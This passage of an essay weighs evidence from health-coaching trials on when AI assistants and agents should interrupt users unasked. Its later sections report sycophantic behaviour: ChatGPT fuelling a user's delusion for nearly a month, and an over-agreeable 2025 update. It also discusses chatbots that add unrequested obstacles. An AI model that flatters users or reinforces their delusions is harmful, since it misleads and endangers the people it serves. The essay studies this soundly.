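| Measured outcome | Steps, lapses or urges, sometimes only app use | Completed tasks, return visits |
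| Randomized silence | At every decision point in many trials | None reported in OpenAI's announcement of break reminders |
| Cap on prompts | Usually six or fewer a day, though one study averaged 17 | OpenAI says it will keep adjusting when reminders appear |
| Developer's stake in more use | Small for most university teams, larger for companies | Subscriptions and revenue per user |

People who join a health-coaching trial have agreed to be coached. A person who connects her email and bank card to Dots so that it can book a class has given it access to a lot of information about her habits, but she hasn't agreed to have it comment on them.

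The developer's stake distinguishes the two settings less clearly. Google ran PEARL and sells Fitbits, and the researchers who evaluated NudgeRank worked for the company that built it. University researchers may have no subscriptions to sell, but they still benefit from a positive result. A published protocol and a comparison group protect readers from both kinds of bias, and a company could provide those too.

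Assistants' developers don't always gain from more use either. When subscribers pay a flat fee, each extra task uses OpenAI's computing power without adding revenue, and Forlini reports that an OpenAI executive called these abilities "compute-heavy". OpenAI gains mainly when people stay subscribed, although regular messages might help keep them. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta promised at launch to keep Muse conversations away from advertising. But *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps. If some of that revenue came from purchases, Meta would have a reason to let Muse suggest them.

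### Asking people, or working it out from their data

Designers might learn from the trials to ask people whether they need help instead of inferring it. In the Florida trial, software meant to detect stress and smoking almost never triggered a usable prompt, and even good detectors gave many false alarms.

A strong objection to applying these findings to assistants is that assistants can have far more information than a chest band or a step counter provides. An assistant with access to someone's email can read an angry message before she sends it, so it doesn't have to guess her state from her pulse. It also can't intervene too late, because the email goes out only when she or the assistant sends it.

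Even with this advantage, most of an assistant's warnings can be wrong when the events it tries to predict are rare. Suppose a user sends 200 emails a month and later regrets two of them. An assistant that recognizes 90% of the regrettable emails and wrongly flags 5% of the others would give an average of 11.7 warnings a month, about 15% of them correct. If better context cut the false alarm rate to 1%, it would give 3.8 warnings, nearly half of them correct. Context could therefore turn a nuisance into a useful feature, but developers would have to measure whether it reduces false alarms.

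*MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for managing stress, gives some reason for caution. It compared a version that had a memory of past conversations and data from a smart ring with one that had neither. People with the first version found it more personal and doubted less often that it understood them, but the two groups rated the chatbot's recommendations about the same. The ring sometimes recorded a run as a swim, and one participant said that the chatbot described nights of good sleep as bad. Feeling understood may keep people using a product even if they don't consider its advice better.

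Asking can also annoy users, especially if the assistant asks "Are you sure?" before every email. It might be better to ask once, at a calm moment, whether the user wants a warning when a message sounds angry. If she says yes, she has stated a goal and agreed to prompts, and the assistant can use all the information it has to decide when to warn her.

Chatbot users usually start the conversation, which also makes asking easier. Someone who has just typed a question is available, and a remark in the reply doesn't interrupt them. This is a good reason to expect users to be more receptive than people in the coaching trials were, at least to remarks related to the question. It applies less to agents that contact people by work chat or text, because those messages arrive like any other notification.

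### Testing a reminder against silence

OpenAI could test fairly easily whether ChatGPT's break reminders work. Whenever a session became long enough for a reminder, ChatGPT would randomly show one or not, and researchers would compare how many people stopped within ten minutes. If 20% stop without a reminder and 22% stop with one, the trial would need about 13,000 sessions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, based on the formula used earlier for smoking and dieting trials and assuming one session per user. That is very large for an academic trial but small for a product with many millions of users.

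Stopping is only a near-term outcome, since a person who stops at 11 pm may be back at 11:20. The trial would also need a group that never gets reminders, to show whether reminders change how much people use ChatGPT over a month and how they feel about it. Button presses don't measure either outcome, since someone can press "This was helpful" and continue for another three hours.

A staged release could provide a group trial at little extra cost. OpenAI first offered its agent, Dots, to higher-paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that a limited rollout would help the company and users learn how people use it. But people who choose to pay $100 a month differ from everyone else, so we can learn little about the agent's effects by comparing them with other users. If OpenAI had instead chosen the first users by lottery from a waiting list,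 it could have compared them with people still waiting. It could then have learned about the effects of Dots as well as how people use it, with the same scarce computing capacity.

Randomly withholding a prompt isn't always acceptable. Developers can compare ways of offering a crisis line number to someone who describes a suicide plan, but they shouldn't withhold the number at random. The method suits prompts of uncertain value that can be skipped with little risk, which includes most reminders and suggestions. Consent is also a problem, because participants in the coaching trials knew they were in a study, and an assistant's users may not. A company can ask its users to opt in, but it will then learn mainly about people who agree to take part.

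An agent also has more options than acting or doing nothing. Dots might order the groceries, ask whether to order them, or do nothing. A test that compares ordering with doing nothing can't show whether asking first would have been better.

### When use is the benefit

The Drink Less trial couldn't show whether people who opened the app drank less, so it seems sensible to judge an assistant by what people do rather than by how much they use it. OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people have done what they came for. But it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

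People may return to an assistant because it is useful, but they may also return out of habit or loneliness, and visit counts can't distinguish these reasons. Askell and colleagues similarly say that people go back to good friends because those friends add real value to their lives, not from compulsion.

The objection is that use means something different for a general-purpose assistant. Someone who asks for a translation and gets a good one has already received the benefit. Also, no single behaviour, such as walking or smoking, would measure success for everyone. For ordinary tasks, then, finished work is a reasonable measure. OpenAI's LifeVal test, for example, measures how well agents do jobs such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists.

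The lesson from the trials applies much more strongly when an assistant claims to improve something outside the conversation, such as a user's health or sleep. Completing a task doesn't show that kind of improvement, since booking a gym class won't make someone fitter if they don't go. Tests of whether a model follows a policy don't show it either. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, but a model could follow it perfectly when warning someone about an angry email, and the warning might still do no good.

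Measuring a chatbot's effect on people is feasible. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a chatbot that challenges people's beliefs about a breakup. One session reduced their distress a week later, compared with people who only filled in the questionnaires. After a month, the chatbot group still seemed better off, but by less, and both groups had continued to improve.

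A user's immediate approval is a particularly risky substitute for such measurements. OpenAI admits that a 2025 update made ChatGPT too agreeable, sometimes at the expense of being helpful. The company withdrew the update and changed how it uses feedback. An assistant that learned from users' ratings when to interrupt could similarly learn to interrupt only with things people like to hear.

### What fades when an agent does the work

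In HeartSteps and VALENTINE, the effect of activity prompts had largely disappeared after about a month. A break reminder that always uses the same wording could easily lose its effect as quickly. The trials used volunteers, and if people who wanted prompts largely stopped responding within weeks, people who never asked for them are unlikely to respond for longer.

But responses to prompts may not fade, since Drink Less found no significant decline in a month. Fading also needn't affect everything an assistant does. A suggestion to walk works only if the person gets up, but if Dots orders the groceries, they still arrive on day 60 even if the user has lost interest in its messages. An agent can avoid habituation by doing the work itself, though the user then makes fewer of her own decisions.

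Requests for approval, by contrast, are prompts that a person sees repeatedly. ChatGPT's Wallet feature completes purchases with the user's approval, according to Ortiz. If people get used to these requests, as HeartSteps users did to walking suggestions, they will probably approve them without reading, because ignoring a request would stop the purchase. The approval step would then protect them less each month. The coaching trials didn't test this, so it is only a hypothesis. A developer could check it with consenting users by occasionally inserting a request with an obvious mistake, such as the wrong delivery address, and counting how many people notice it in the first week and in the tenth.

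### Sensible theories and the people they don't fit

In PEARL, matching messages to the barriers people reported worked no better than choosing messages at random, even though the idea was sensible. Designers of assistants have plausible theories too, such as that a pause helps people think, and these may also fail when tested.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six versions of that idea. They asked 24 people to do short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six that made them work harder. One wouldn't answer prompts of fewer than 20 words. Another hid its reply, showing it for only 15 seconds at a time, and a third answered only with questions. All six made people feel more strongly that the text was their own, but they also increased workload and made the tasks take longer. The effects on how well people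 remembered the material were mixed. The same obstacle helped some people stay involved and got in the way of others, depending on what they were trying to do.

This study tested unrequested obstacles rather than unrequested help, and its participants had agreed to do the tasks, whereas people at home could switch to another chatbot. Still, it suggests that a developer can't determine whether a pause is good for users by reasoning about users in general.

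Not every remark an assistant makes needs a trial. If a user is about to miss a flight, the assistant should tell her. That prompt relies on a departure time she can check and a goal she obviously has. Testing matters more when a prompt depends on an assumption about her mind, such as that she is tired, that she will regret something, or that a question will calm her down.

People also differ in how they react to being challenged. In the breakup trial, some found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable and others valued it. An average effect could hide both reactions, which is one reason to look for people who do worse. Another is that assistants have so many users that a harm affecting a tiny share of them can still affect many people. For example, one in 10,000 of Muse's first 10 million accounts is 1,000 people.

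Randomized trials are poorly suited to finding rare harms. If a prompt doubled the rate of a serious harm from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A large company could enrol that many people, but it would have to recognize the harm when it occurred, and it should act long before the trial finished.

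Reading individual cases is a better way to start. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes more than a million words of conversation in which ChatGPT encouraged a man named Allan Brooks, for nearly a month, in the delusion that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. One case can't show how common such episodes are, but this one suggests that tools for finding them existed.

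Developers can also search for milder problems across many conversations. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examines 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model was undermining users' judgment, and reports that the potential for this appears to be increasing. Such a search can show developers where to look, but to find out whether a prompt caused a problem, they still need to compare people who received the prompt with people who didn't.

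### Should an assistant interrupt an impulse nobody asked it to curb?

Suppose a woman asks her assistant at 11 pm to order three bottles of wine. In March, while talking about something else, she mentioned that she wanted to drink less. The assistant could place the order or bring up what she said.

The best argument for bringing it up is that the assistant isn't neutral even if it stays silent, because it has already made the impulse easier to act on. Without it, she would have had to find a shop, fill a basket and enter her card details, and she might have changed her mind along the way. Putting a small obstacle back can work in other settings. Chen and Gero review studies in which goal reminders, delays and lockouts reduced distraction and mindless scrolling, although they also annoyed people. A one-line question takes her a few seconds to answer, she can still order the wine, and many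 people would want a friend to say something.

Some evidence suggests that even people who aren't trying to change can benefit. Young adults who weren't seeking treatment binge drank less after receiving Suffoletto and colleagues' texts with feedback. But they had agreed to join a study about drinking, and no text arrived while they were ordering.

However, the assistant doesn't know that this is an impulse. The wine may be for a dinner party, or she may have decided since March that she drinks a reasonable amount. Trial participants declared a goal that lasted for weeks or months and could leave when they no longer held it, whereas a remark in an assistant's memory has no obvious expiry date. She may also feel watched or embarrassed, as some Quit Sense users did, and stop telling the assistant things. The assistant would then lose the context that made its help useful.

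Someone also has to decide which impulses an assistant should interrupt. If the developer decides, one company's view of good behaviour will reach millions of people who never chose it, and its commercial interests may affect which impulses it picks. A company that earned money from purchases would have little reason to question them, and a subscription service gains nothing by asking people to reconsider subscribing. These concerns apply even if every prompt is polite and easy to dismiss.

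An assistant has the strongest case for speaking up when the action is hard to undo, the person is already talking to it, and the decision remains hers. Sending an angry email meets all three conditions, and OpenAI's policy of mentioning the likely regret and then respecting the choice seems right there. The case for speaking up about the wine is less clear, because she can leave the bottles unopened or return them, and the assistant would be relying on an old remark and a guess about her evening.

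A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to place the order and ask her on another day, when she isn't buying anything, whether she still wants to drink less and would like a reminder when she orders alcohol. She didn't request that question either, but it interrupts her only once and doesn't delay something she wants now. If she says yes, a reminder next Friday will support a goal she has confirmed, as in the coaching trials. If she says no, the assistant should drop the subject. Some people who say no would have benefited from reminders, but the coaching trials offer no evidence about prompting people who have refused.
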